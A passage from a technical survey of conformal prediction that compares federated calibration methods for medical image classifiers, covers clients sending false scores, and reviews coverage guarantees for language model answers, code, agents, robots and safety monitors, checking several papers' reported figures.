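| 114 skin conditions, clients split by skin type | 18.2 | 21.3 | 22.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the sets were 3.5 times as large as with central training for federated averaging, and 1.2 times as large for TCT. FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that discourages clients from moving far from the shared network, did about as badly as the original. The differences between clients caused most of the increase. When Lu and colleagues trained by federated averaging on CIFAR-100, the average set had 7.5 classes if they dealt out the classes at random and 21.1 if each of 20 clients had only five. (Their text has these two numbers the wrong way round, as their own plot shows.)

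Better accuracy explains part of TCT's advantage. Lu and colleagues tried to remove this effect by comparing only CIFAR-100 images that all three federated networks classified correctly. On these images, the average set had 3.2 classes for TCT and 13.2 for federated averaging. They attributed the difference to better calibrated probabilities. But the comparison does not fully separate calibration from accuracy, because the threshold comes from all the calibration images, including those a network misclassifies. A less accurate network therefore has larger sets even for images it classifies correctly.

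A second comparison, of two losses in the second stage of TCT, shows this more clearly. The network classified 61% of images correctly when trained with the cross-entropy and 58% with the squared error. However, the average prediction set grew from 6.5 classes with the cross-entropy to 12.1 with the squared error, and from 18.0 to 78.8 with the APS score. The squared error had produced tiny, badly calibrated probabilities that temperature scaling could not fully repair. Accuracy is thus a poor guide to set size when two networks are similarly accurate. A low calibration error does not guarantee small sets either, so ensembles may not give smaller sets even though they had the best calibrated probabilities in the skin-lesion comparison by Koole and colleagues.

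The choice of score decides which images the sets miss. For TCT on CIFAR-100, Lu and colleagues sorted the test images by set size and measured coverage in each quarter:

| Score | Smallest sets | Second quarter | Third quarter | Largest sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus probability | 97% | 93% | 86% | 81% |
| APS | 96% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| RAPS | 94% | 92% | 89% | 88% |

The first score gives the smallest sets overall, but they omit the correct class for nearly a fifth of the images in the last quarter. APS avoids this only by producing sets that are too large, averaging 37.6 classes in that quarter compared with 10.1 for the first score.

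Lu and colleagues measured coverage for all clients together, which is also what their theorem addresses, so none of these figures shows coverage at the worst client. They also tested a threshold from a single client's calibration data, on CIFAR-100 with five classes per client. It gave the right coverage for that client but not for the others. They report only overall coverage for the split by skin type, although it was a natural place to check for unequal treatment of patients.

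### Leaving out the uncertain cases

Set size can also be used to decide which cases a network should leave to a doctor. Lu and colleagues tried this on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs from two dermatology atlases that shows 114 skin conditions. The network's top answer was right for 53% of the images. When they dropped the half with the largest sets, accuracy on the rest rose to 77%. It reached 90% when they dropped 70% of the images and 95% at 80%.

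Out of 100 patients, the network would answer for 50 and get about 38 right. It would have been right for about 15 of the 50 it passes on to a doctor. The ranking therefore separates easy from hard cases, but a 23% error rate on the answered cases is far too high for the network to be used without a doctor. To reach 95% accuracy, it has to leave four in five patients to the doctor.

The coverage theorem does not guarantee any level of accuracy among the selected cases, and Lu and colleagues describe the procedure as a heuristic. They do not compare it with ranking the images by the network's highest probability, which needs no prediction sets, so the experiment doesn't show that set size is the better signal.

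### Why averaging the clients' thresholds goes wrong

Lu and colleagues used the same skin photographs to compare ways of combining the clients' calibration scores. T-Digest summaries gave almost the same coverage as pooling the scores. Averaging the clients' own thresholds gave coverage that missed the target, especially at lower targets.

For example, scores might be spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 at one hospital, and between 0 and 1 at a second hospital of equal size.

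| Target | Thresholds of the two hospitals | Their average | Coverage with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.18 and 0.90 | 0.54 | 77% (100% and 54%) |
| 50% | 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.30 | 65% (100% and 30%) |

For the same two hospitals, the average threshold is too low at one coverage target and too high at the other. Pooling the scores would give thresholds of 0.80 and 0.17, and the right overall coverage at both targets. The second hospital would still have only 80% coverage at the higher target, because no single threshold can suit both hospitals.

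A method from 2026 nevertheless uses an average. Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity*, propose FedWQ-CP, in which each client sends its threshold q_k and the size n_k of its calibration set, and the server computes

q = Σ_k (n_k / N) · q_k.

They acknowledge that this is a heuristic without a finite-sample guarantee. Their theorem covers only the limit in which the calibration sets grow and the clients' thresholds converge to the pooled threshold.

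They tested it with six simulated clients, three with strong networks and three with weak ones, at a target coverage of 95%. The table gives the average set size and the worst client's coverage, which is the lowest of the six clients' median coverages over ten runs. "Pooled scores" is the method of Lu and colleagues, and the last column shows the quantile-of-quantiles method of Humbert and colleagues.

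| Images (2026 experiment) | FedWQ-CP | Pooled scores | Quantile-of-quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 99.7%, 3.0 | 100%, 7.3 | 100%, 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 95.8%, 5.8 | 96.9%, 6.5 | 100%, 10.0 |
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 96.8%, 3.5 | 98.0%, 4.2 | 99.9%, 6.9 |
| Blood cells, 8 classes | 97.7%, 3.1 | 99.5%, 5.0 | 99.9%, 7.8 |
| Kidney tissue, 8 classes | 94.1%, 4.8 | 95.7%, 5.2 | 100%, 8.0 |

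FedWQ-CP produced the smallest sets on every dataset, and a client's coverage fell below 95% only on kidney tissue. All three methods apply a single threshold to the same scores, so they differ only in how high they set it. FedWQ-CP's sets were smaller because its threshold happened to be lower, and the other two methods covered more than required. In the two-hospital example, the same tendency toward a lower threshold would have cut coverage to 77%.

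The sets are also very large. An ordinary network for handwritten digits is correct well over 95% of the time, so listing only its top answer would meet the target with one digit per set. Sets of three digits are therefore a poor result, as are sets containing half the classes on CIFAR-10. The APS score is probably a major cause, as it was in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

All six clients in this experiment trained on the same shared data and were tested on the same images, so only their networks and calibration sets differed. The "worst client" in the table is therefore the worst network on a common population, whereas a hospital would want to know about results for its own patients.

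### Choosing a threshold for each patient

Kumar, Alam and Chakraborty (2026), in *TrustFed*, go the other way and pick a threshold for every new image. Each hospital keeps its own threshold and stores the network's internal features of its calibration images. When a new image arrives:

1. The server sends the features of the image to all hospitals.
2. Each hospital replies with the distance to its most similar calibration image.
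3. The server selects the one or two hospitals with the smallest distances.
4. It uses the higher of their thresholds.

The abstract promises finite-sample coverage guarantees, but the paper contains no theorem. A simple one is available. If the patient's own hospital is among those selected, the threshold is at least as high as that hospital's own, which is valid for the patient. The set can therefore miss the truth only if the hospital's own set would have missed it too, or if the server failed to select that hospital. Hence, on average over calibration sets,

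error at a hospital ≤ ε + share of its patients for whom the server does not select it.

If the server misses the right hospital for 5% of patients, the error is at most 15% at ε = 0.1. However, the server usually doesn't need to infer the hospital, because a hospital usually knows which patients are its own and can apply its own threshold directly. The method makes more sense for images of unknown origin or for a clinic that has no calibration data, though the bound does not apply to such a clinic.

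The experiments used over 430,000 images from six medical collections, again with simulated clients. These are the results at a 90% target when the clients had different classes:

| Images (2026 experiment) | Pooled scores | Each client's own threshold | TrustFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 89%, 2.2 | 90%, 2.2 | 90%, 2.2 |
| Retina | 89%, 2.8 | 89%, 2.6 | 92%, 3.3 |
| Abdominal CT | 89%, 2.2 | 90%, 1.8 | 93%, 2.2 |
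| Skin lesions | 89%, 2.1 | 89%, 1.9 | 91%, 2.5 |
| Colon tissue | 94%, 3.3 | 94%, 3.6 | 93%, 3.5 |
| Kidney tissue | 90%, 4.8 | 90%, 3.7 | 92%, 4.4 |

Kumar and colleagues write that existing methods covered too little and that TrustFed reached the target without inflating the sets. Their results support this only weakly. At the 90% target, the alternatives fell short by at most one percentage point. At the 80% target, pooling covered only 76% on colon tissue and 77% on CT images, but the clients' own thresholds never covered less than 79%. At the 90% target, those thresholds also gave smaller sets than TrustFed on the four collections for which the server consulted two hospitals, as expected, because TrustFed takes the higher of two values.

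The researchers chose to consult the smallest number of hospitals that reached the target coverage. They do not describe separate data for this choice. If they made it on the test images, the good coverage in the last column is partly a result of the selection. They also state that coverage varied less between clients than with other methods, but they give no figures for single clients, so the worst client's coverage is unknown.

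When all clients had the same mix of classes and differed only in size, the three methods gave nearly the same results. With pooled scores, the average prediction set for kidney tissue fell from 4.8 answers to 2.6. As in Lu and colleagues' earlier experiments, differences between clients' data affected set size far more than the choice of method for combining thresholds.

### Clients that send false scores

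All of these tests assume honest clients. A client could send false numbers to make the prediction sets miss the true answer more often or become too large to be useful. A software fault could have the same effects.

FedWQ-CP is especially vulnerable to dishonest clients because the server doesn't check the calibration set size that each client reports. Suppose five honest hospitals each report 100 lesions and a threshold of 0.90, and a sixth reports 10,000 lesions and a threshold of 0. The weighted average threshold is about 0.04, and nearly every prediction set is empty.

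Pooled scores are more robust in one direction. If a share β of the scores is false and very low, coverage for the honest clients falls from 1 − ε to about

(1 − ε − β) / (1 − β).

When the false scores are the lowest ones and ε = 0.1, coverage is 89% if they make up 10% of the total and 83% if they make up 40%. False scores do more damage when they are the highest ones. Once these exceed a fraction ε of the total, the threshold is itself a false score and the prediction sets include every label.

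The quantile-of-quantiles method can tolerate a few hospitals that report falsely low thresholds. In the earlier case of nine hospitals with 99 lesions each, the server uses the 8th smallest threshold, and the error exceeds 10% in 1.1% of draws. If one hospital reports 0, that share rises to about 2%. With two such hospitals it is about 4%, still within δ = 0.05, and with three it is nearly 8%. But two hospitals that report very high thresholds would make every prediction set too large to be useful.

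Rob-FCP, a method from 2024, is designed to identify the false reports before computing the threshold. Each client sends a histogram of its scores, and the server measures the distance between each pair of histograms. The server then adds up each client's distances to its nearest neighbours and excludes the clients with the highest totals. The method works if honest clients resemble each other and outnumber dishonest ones. Dishonest clients that send identical histograms are close to one another, so there must be fewer of them than the number of neighbours included in each total.

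An honest hospital with unusual patients also has an unusual histogram, so this method may exclude it. If its patients are harder to classify than average, excluding it lowers the threshold, even though these patients most need a higher one. In a benchmark that gives every client different classes, all the histograms may look suspicious. Scores alone cannot distinguish an unusual hospital from a dishonest one, so the server would need other evidence, such as an audit of a few cases.

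### How far artificial splits resemble hospitals

The three federated experiments above all divide public datasets by computer, and they share several medical collections, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

Splitting data by class makes the mix of classes differ more between clients than it does between hospitals. A specialised centre may see mostly melanoma, but hardly any dermatology department sees only two of seven diagnoses. The factor of 3.5 for federated averaging on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably close to a worst case for differences in class mix. The gaps on the 114 skin conditions were smaller, perhaps because milder splits do less harm, or perhaps because that network was pretrained on ImageNet, while most of the others were trained from scratch.

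In other respects the simulated clients are too similar. All images of a class come from the same source, so a melanoma looks the same at every client. The methods for label shift require this condition, and the benchmark automatically meets it. Real hospitals also disagree about diagnoses, and dividing a single collection by class would not reveal a problem like the white backgrounds in Koole and colleagues' data.

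Randomly dividing images into calibration and test sets also hides the effect of any change over time, because it makes the two sets exchangeable within each client, whatever else differs. In practice, a hospital calibrates on last year's patients and applies the threshold to this year's. To imitate this, an experiment would have to split each hospital's data by date.

FLamby, a 2022 collection of medical datasets for federated learning, would be better test material because it keeps the original division between institutions. Lu and colleagues cite it, but neither they nor the two groups from 2026 used it. A convincing test would keep such a division, calibrate on older cases, and report coverage and set size separately for every hospital. For a hospital with 100 test cases, a measured coverage of 84% would still be compatible with a true value of 90%, so distinguishing chance from a failed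 method would take several hundred labelled cases from each of the hospitals with the lowest coverage.

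## Experiments on language models, whose possible answers cannot be listed

An image classifier can compute a score for each of 1,000 classes and list the classes that score at or below the threshold. A language model can't score every possible answer. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different texts of 20 tokens.

A question can have many correct answers that differ only in wording. In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca-7B who plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter films. The reference answer was "Thomas Andrew Felton" and the model answered "Tom Felton", which a word-for-word comparison counts as an error. Calibration therefore needs a person, a formula that compares words, or another language model to judge whether each answer is right. The guarantee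 covers only correctness as judged by the chosen method.

Prediction sets for the next token avoid both problems, because the vocabulary is finite and the next token in a text is known. But coverage for tokens does not give a guarantee for the whole answer, as Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Four other methods change what the model outputs:

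| Method | Output | Guarantee | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal language modeling | Several sampled answers | At least one is acceptable for a share 1 − ε of questions | The reader has to choose between answers |
| Claim removal | One shortened answer | Every remaining claim is true for a share 1 − ε of questions | Length |
| Partial programs | A program with gaps | The reference program fits for a share 1 − ε of tasks | Code |
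| Selective generation | A full answer or "I don't know" | At most a share ε of the answers given are wrong | Questions answered |

The guarantee for claim removal holds on average over calibration sets, and the other three have PAC guarantees. All four guarantees apply to new questions from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

### Sampling until one answer is probably good

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set one answer at a time:

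1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if the model gives it too low a probability, or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples. Otherwise return to step 1.

The procedure's three parameters are the limit on probability, the limit on similarity, and the confidence at which sampling stops. Learn then Test, the risk-control method described earlier, sets their values. A miss here is a calibration question whose set contains no acceptable answer.

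If every sample had an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, seven samples would all fail only 8% of the time. In practice the chance varies between questions. If the model fails to produce an acceptable answer in 20 attempts for 15% of questions, no stopping rule reaches ε = 0.1, and the method finds no valid setting.

In 2023 Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with δ = 0.05 and 100 trials. The average error never exceeded the limit. On the trivia questions, which LLaMA-13B answered, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half the size of those produced by drawing a fixed number of samples. On the reports and summaries, which are longer texts, the set sizes were similar for both approaches.

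Users can't tell from the guarantee which answer in the set is the good one, so a doctor given four different X-ray reports still has to look at the X-ray.

### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's method returns a single answer and treats it as a prediction set. The answer "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" represents the set of more specific statements that imply it, including the true statement that he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. An answer is therefore correct exactly when its set contains the truth, and deleting details from the answer enlarges the set.

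The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into claims and gives each claim a score, with higher scores for more doubtful claims. In the version that worked best, the model answers the same question five more times, and claims missing from most of these answers get high scores.
2. A judge marks every claim as true or false. For each answer, record the lowest score of any false claim, or infinity if there is none.
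3. Sort these n numbers and take the ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋-th smallest as the threshold q. These brackets mean rounding down.
4. In a new answer, delete every claim with a score of q or higher, and merge the rest into a text.

The rank argument applies again. A false claim survives only if the lowest score among the new answer's false claims is below q. That score must then be among the ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋ lowest of n + 1 numbers, which happens with probability at most ε.

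Take nine calibration answers whose lowest false scores are 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.61, 0.70, 0.85 and infinity. For ε = 0.2 the threshold is the second smallest, 0.30. For ε = 0.1 it is the smallest, 0.15. A made-up answer about melanoma then changes as follows:

| Claim | True? | Score | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma is a skin cancer | Yes | 0.02 | Kept | Kept |
| It starts in cells that make pigment | Yes | 0.10 | Kept | Kept |
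| It can spread to other organs | Yes | 0.22 | Kept | Deleted |
| Having many moles raises the risk | Yes | 0.38 | Deleted | Deleted |
| It appears only on skin exposed to the sun | No | 0.45 | Deleted | Deleted |

The false claim is removed in both cases, along with one or two true ones. If the model had confidently given the false claim a score of 0.05, the claim would have stayed, and this answer would be one of the errors allowed under ε.

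The 2024 experiments used GPT-4 and 50 questions from each of three datasets. Before filtering, about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were entirely correct. Filtering raised this to about 80% and removed about half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, filtering raised correctness by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised correctness by about the same amount and removed a tenth of the claims. Over 1,000 random splits, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points, because each split had only 25 questions for calibration and 25 for testing.

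The steps that remain after filtering may all be correct and still not answer the question. In one of the mathematics problems, GPT-4 had to add i^5, i^−25 and i^45. It got the second term wrong and gave 3i instead of i. The filter removed the errors, but the correct steps it kept did not solve the problem. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining steps to be coherent as well as true.

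The filter can delete every claim in an answer, and an empty answer counts as correct. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the filter empties 600 of 1,000 answers. The guarantee allows 100 wrong answers, and all of them could be among the 400 that still contain a claim, so the error rate among those 400 could be 25%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that claim removal left many answers empty or useless when the target for correctness was high. They tested Qwen3, Llama 3 and other open models on biographies of 601 people and about 1,000 questions from each of the search and mathematics datasets, and gave the models reference texts containing the relevant information. They recommend reporting the share of non-empty answers and the share of those that are correct.

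Larger models did not reliably give better scores. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the version with 32 billion, and small networks trained to check whether a text supports a claim matched or beat the language models. According to the paper, such a checker needs less than a hundredth of the computation. For the language model that needs the least computation, the paper's estimates for one pass differ by a factor of about 30, so the larger figure may include the five ratings averaged for each claim.

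A single threshold also applies to easy and obscure questions alike. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses quantile regression to adjust the scores to each question, much as Gibbs and colleagues do for groups. The method keeps the guarantee on average over questions and is meant to make coverage more even across them.

### Programs with gaps

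Code has a structure that makes large sets easy to write down. Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, replace doubtful parts of a program with gaps. The partial program then stands for every program that someone could get by filling the gaps. One of their database queries becomes:

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries AS t1 JOIN ?? on ?? WHERE t1.countryname = "usa"

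The model had left out one of the tables that the query needed, and the correct query fits the gaps.

To choose the gaps, the method arranges the model's most likely program as a tree, in which each branch is a complete unit such as a list or a condition. Each leaf gets a score of −log p, where p is the model's probability for it, so a leaf with p = 0.99 scores 0.01 and one with p = 0.4 scores 0.92. For each of a series of limits, an optimiser removes as few leaves as possible while keeping the total score of the remaining leaves within the limit. It may cut only a few branches, usually one to three, and anything it removes at one limit must also be removed at every lower limit. The sets are therefore nested, like those from an ordinary threshold, and the PAC rule can be used to select the highest limit with few enough calibration misses.

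In the 2023 experiments with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.15, the method removed about 45% of the tree for database queries and about 55% for Python. Coverage met the target in every case. The query model's first attempt matched the reference about 70% of the time. Even if the method had removed all the code from the other 30%, it would still have had to remove about a fifth of the code from the correct programs, on average, to reach 45%.

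The correctness check here is stricter than necessary because it counts a working program as a miss if it differs from the reference. This probably makes the gaps larger. The guarantee doesn't help programmers fill the gaps, and Khakhar and colleagues did not test whether programmers find partial programs useful.

### Answering only some questions

Selective generation leaves the answer unchanged and decides whether to give it. If the score passes a threshold, the user sees the answer, and otherwise "I don't know". Lee and colleagues limit the error among the answers given:

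P_cal [ P( answer wrong | answer given ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Refusals don't count as correct, so this guarantee avoids the problem with empty answers in claim removal. It is harder to prove because a stricter threshold doesn't always reduce the error. If the model is most confident about some of its mistakes, a stricter threshold removes correct answers and leaves those mistakes. When the method can't meet the target, it reports the lowest error limit that it can prove.

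The 2023 tests used search questions with ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.02. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73% of them and Alpaca-7B answered 32%. The reported error rates, 15.9% and 6.9%, are surprisingly low for a method designed to answer as many questions as the limit ε allows. Dividing each rate by the share of questions answered gives about 22% for both models, so the reported rates may be shares of all questions. In that case, the error rate among answered questions was still within the limit but much closer to it.

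The method could prove the 25% limit when the score was the agreement between repeated answers, but not when it was only GPT-3.5-Turbo's probability for its answer. With the agreement score, it answered 78% of the questions.

Other systems refuse uncertain questions but have no such proof. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its threshold on held-out questions, but it explicitly does not claim a conformal guarantee.

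### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes enter the guarantee directly. Lee and colleagues break down the true number of errors as

true errors = answers judged wrong + wrong answers judged right − right answers judged wrong.

Lee and colleagues use a sample labelled by people to bound an automatic judge's mistakes, and then use the judge to label thousands of further questions. For example, if the judge rejects 200 of 1,000 answers, but 30 of those are right and 50 of the answers it accepts are wrong, the true number of errors is 200 − 30 + 50 = 220. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) applies a simpler version to code, increasing the estimated error to allow for programs wrongly judged correct. Both methods need some reliable labels.

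Lenient judges are especially harmful when the method samples many answers. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, independently of each other, and the model gives 20 bad answers to a question it can't answer, the judge has a 33% chance of accepting at least one. Calibration would then count that question as covered.

Some automatic judges are also very crude. When Quach and colleagues picked out single sentences from the sampled reports, they accepted a sentence if its word overlap with a reference sentence was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. "The heart is not enlarged" scores about 0.89 against "The heart is enlarged", so this judge can accept a sentence that contradicts the reference. Their test for whole reports is better because it compares 14 medical labels, but another network assigns those labels.

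Human labels can also be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier labels by paid online workers that they checked every claim themselves. Chen and colleagues used gpt-5-nano, a small model, as the judge and compared a sample of its labels with human ones. In several experiments gpt-5-nano also wrote the answers, and a judge is likely to miss errors that it would also make.

### New questions and new models

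Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when answers contain a larger share of plausible errors than the calibration data. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones chosen to resemble the model's own mistakes. Correctness dropped well below the target. Calibrating on answers with the same share of false claims restored it, but many more answers were empty. With 25% false claims in the test answers and only 10% in the calibration data, correctness was still far too low. This test is harsher than most ordinary changes in users' questions, because the researchers chose false claims that were hard to detect.

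Replacing the model after calibration also breaks exchangeability, even if the questions stay the same. The guarantee can then fail even when the new model is more accurate. Suppose 30% of the old model's answers contain a false claim and the filter catches two thirds of these, leaving 10% of all answers wrong. If the new model makes half as many errors but assigns high confidence to all of them, the old threshold catches none, and 15% of the new model's answers are wrong.

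In the closest available test, Chen and colleagues calibrated a threshold on the GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. Correctness fell below the target in some cases, most clearly in mathematics. Some scores met the target but deleted many more true claims, and they did not meet it reliably with other models. People had labelled the GPT-4 claims, while gpt-5-nano labelled the others, so part of the drop in correctness could come from the change of labeller.

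Recalibrating for each new model is slow because a judge has to check every claim in the new calibration answers. With 50 questions, as in each of Mohri and Hashimoto's datasets, coverage would still vary by about 4 percentage points between calibration sets.

### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching, running programs and reading the results. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the steps of one run are not statistically independent.

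Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured agents' confidence with four models in runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps hid the agents' overconfidence late in the runs. The researchers also show that confidence can be calibrated at every step but not for the whole run. These experiments measured calibration, so they don't show whether a coverage guarantee would hold.

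Treating a whole run as a single example can restore exchangeability. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (2026) does something similar for questions about a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), scoring the complete path from question to answer instead of each link. Selective generation could likewise apply to agents if each calibration example were a separate task and a judge decided whether the final result was right.

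That guarantee would cover only the final result. If an agent deletes the wrong files at step 12, an "I don't know" at step 50 comes too late. A rule that can stop the agent at any step could prevent this, but an agent that can't take one action may try another, and its later steps then differ from those in runs recorded without the rule. The calibration runs therefore have to include the stopping rule, and each threshold tried may require new runs.

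## How a prediction set supports a safety claim and where the step fails

A coverage guarantee limits how often predictions are wrong, but a safety claim has to limit how often actions do harm. A short argument leads from one to the other:

1. The prediction set contains the true state of the world in all but a share ε of cases.
2. The system takes only actions that are safe for every state in the set.
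3. The system therefore takes an unsafe action in at most a share ε of cases.

Suppose a car predicts the path of a pedestrian ahead, and its prediction set contains every path that stays within q metres of the predicted one. If the car picks a route that avoids all of these paths, it can hit the pedestrian only if the pedestrian leaves the set, which is rare. A collision on any other route that avoids the set requires the same event, so the car can compare any number of routes after seeing the set without weakening the guarantee.

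*When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on planning safe routes among other moving agents, expresses safety as a distance. If x is the car's position, y the pedestrian's and d the safety margin, the condition is

‖x − y‖ − d ≥ 0.

The car has only the predicted position ŷ. By the triangle inequality, ‖x − y‖ is at least ‖x − ŷ‖ − ‖ŷ − y‖, and the last term is at most q whenever the set contains the true position y. In that case, staying d + q from the predicted position keeps the car at least d from the true one. With a margin of d = 1 metre and q = 0.8 metres, the car has to stay 1.8 metres from the predicted position.

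The bound is conservative, since a pedestrian who leaves the set by turning away from the road counts as a miss but causes no accident. The second premise can be hard to meet. If the prediction set fills the whole street, the car can only stop, so stopping must also be safe. It usually is in a car park but not on a motorway.

### Robots that ask a person

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this argument to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

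1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks a letter. The score of each option is one minus the model's probability for its letter.
3. The prediction set contains every option that scores at most q.
4. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option from the set or stops the robot.

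If a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl, its prediction set may contain both bowls, and the robot then asks which one to use. If the person always answers correctly, the robot can choose a wrong action only if the set omits the right one.

Ren and colleagues used the PAC rule with 400 labelled scenarios and δ = 0.01. For ε = 0.15, the rule allows 43 calibration misses. Labelling the scenarios took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

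In simulation, a robot arm followed vague instructions to move blocks and bowls, such as one to move "a few blocks". In 200 trials for each kind of ambiguity, KnowNo came closest overall to the target of 85% success. The main alternative, which was uncalibrated, listed options until the model's probabilities added up to a chosen total. At some success rates, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than this method.

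The researchers then tested two physical robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target of 75%. The other worked in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The researchers tuned the uncalibrated rule to choose the right plan about as often as KnowNo, so that the amount of help would be comparable.

| Robot and method (2023 experiment) | Right plan | Task completed | Average set | Asked for help |
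|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.7 options | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, uncalibrated rule | 76% | 72% | 2.0 | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | – | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.2 | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated rule | 87% | 75% | 2.4 | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | – | never |

The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, short of the 85% target, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not its execution. A robot that correctly decides to pick up the plastic bowl can still drop it. Ren and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the assumptions that the text given to the model describes all relevant objects and that people help faithfully. If the person chose wrongly 5% of the times the kitchen robot asked, that alone would raise the error rate by about 3 percentage points.

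The robots also needed a lot of help. The sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92% of its 50 trials. With GPT-3.5, a language model that favoured the answer letters D and E regardless of what they stood for, the planner for the kitchen tasks still chose the right plan 87% of the time but had to ask for help in 86% of cases. As with image classifiers, the guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the system is less useful. These language models date from 2022 and 2023. With a better one, the robots should need help less often, but the new model would need its own calibration.

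### Networks that stop or hand over

The same reasoning works when the network answers a single question, such as whether it is safe to continue. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) puts Clopper-Pearson limits on how often a network is right and uses them in two systems.

The first was a simulated indoor robot that navigates by camera and must not hit the furniture. Its navigation policy was safe in only about 30% of runs. A second network watched the camera images and made the robot brake when it judged that one more step could make a safe stop impossible. A run can become unsafe only if the original policy would have led to danger and the second network stayed silent at the critical moment, so

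P(unsafe run) ≤ P(the policy leads to danger) × P(no alarm at the critical moment | danger).

If the first factor is 70% and ε = 0.1, the monitor may miss at most one in seven critical moments. Park and colleagues computed an upper confidence limit for each factor, assigning half of δ to each, and chose the least sensitive alarm that still kept the product within ε.

With 20,000 calibration runs and δ = 0.01, the system reached the intended safety rate, while a fixed alarm cutoff of 0.5 did not. But because the robot stops when it senses danger and does not look for another route, it can reach its goal safely in at most about 30% of runs. The guarantee also applies only to the simulator, and Park and colleagues did not address transfer to a real building.

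The second system saves computation by using a fast network to classify an image if that network is confident enough, and a slower, more accurate network otherwise. Here ε limits the extra error compared with always using the slow network. Only images on which the two networks disagree can add error. For example, suppose the fast network answers 60 of 1,000 images differently from the slow one. If the fast network is wrong on 45 of these and the slow one would have been wrong on 25, the extra error is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. The method again uses confidence limits instead of raw counts.

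In the ImageNet experiment, with 20,000 calibration images, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.001, the error rose from 22.3% to 23.3%, within the limit of 24.3%. The number of arithmetic operations fell by 32%, and the measured running time on a graphics processor fell by 54%. A version that used plain averages instead of confidence bounds was even faster, but its error was 24.5%, above the limit. This system is the clearest example of why the confidence bounds are useful, though its guarantee covers only accuracy and does not limit harm.

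### Many decisions in a row

A limit on the error of one decision can be far too weak for a system that makes many. At ε = 0.01, the chance of at least one miss in 100 independent decisions is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

The figure can be very different if the decisions depend on each other. If all the misses fell on foggy trips, and those trips made up 1% of the total, only 1% of trips would contain a miss. If the misses were instead spread as evenly as possible, every trip of 100 decisions could contain one.

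The sum of the error probabilities of individual decisions is an upper limit on the probability of at least one error, however the decisions depend on each other. To keep that sum to 5% over 100 decisions, each decision may have an error probability of at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005. A PAC guarantee at that level with δ = 0.05 needs about 5,990 independent calibration examples with no misses, because 0.9995^5,990 is just under 0.05. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, for which the same calculation requires about 2.2 million examples.

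The alternative is to calibrate on whole runs, as in the half-cheetah test. The score of a run is the worst score of any step:

s(run) = max_t s(x_t, y_t).

This score is at most q exactly when every step's set contains the truth. One threshold therefore covers the whole run with probability 1 − ε, and the system can apply it at each step without knowing what comes later. For ε = δ = 0.05, 59 independent runs are enough. If each run has 100 steps, that is 5,900 labelled decisions, nearly the same number as before, but the steps within a run no longer have to be independent, and they almost never are.

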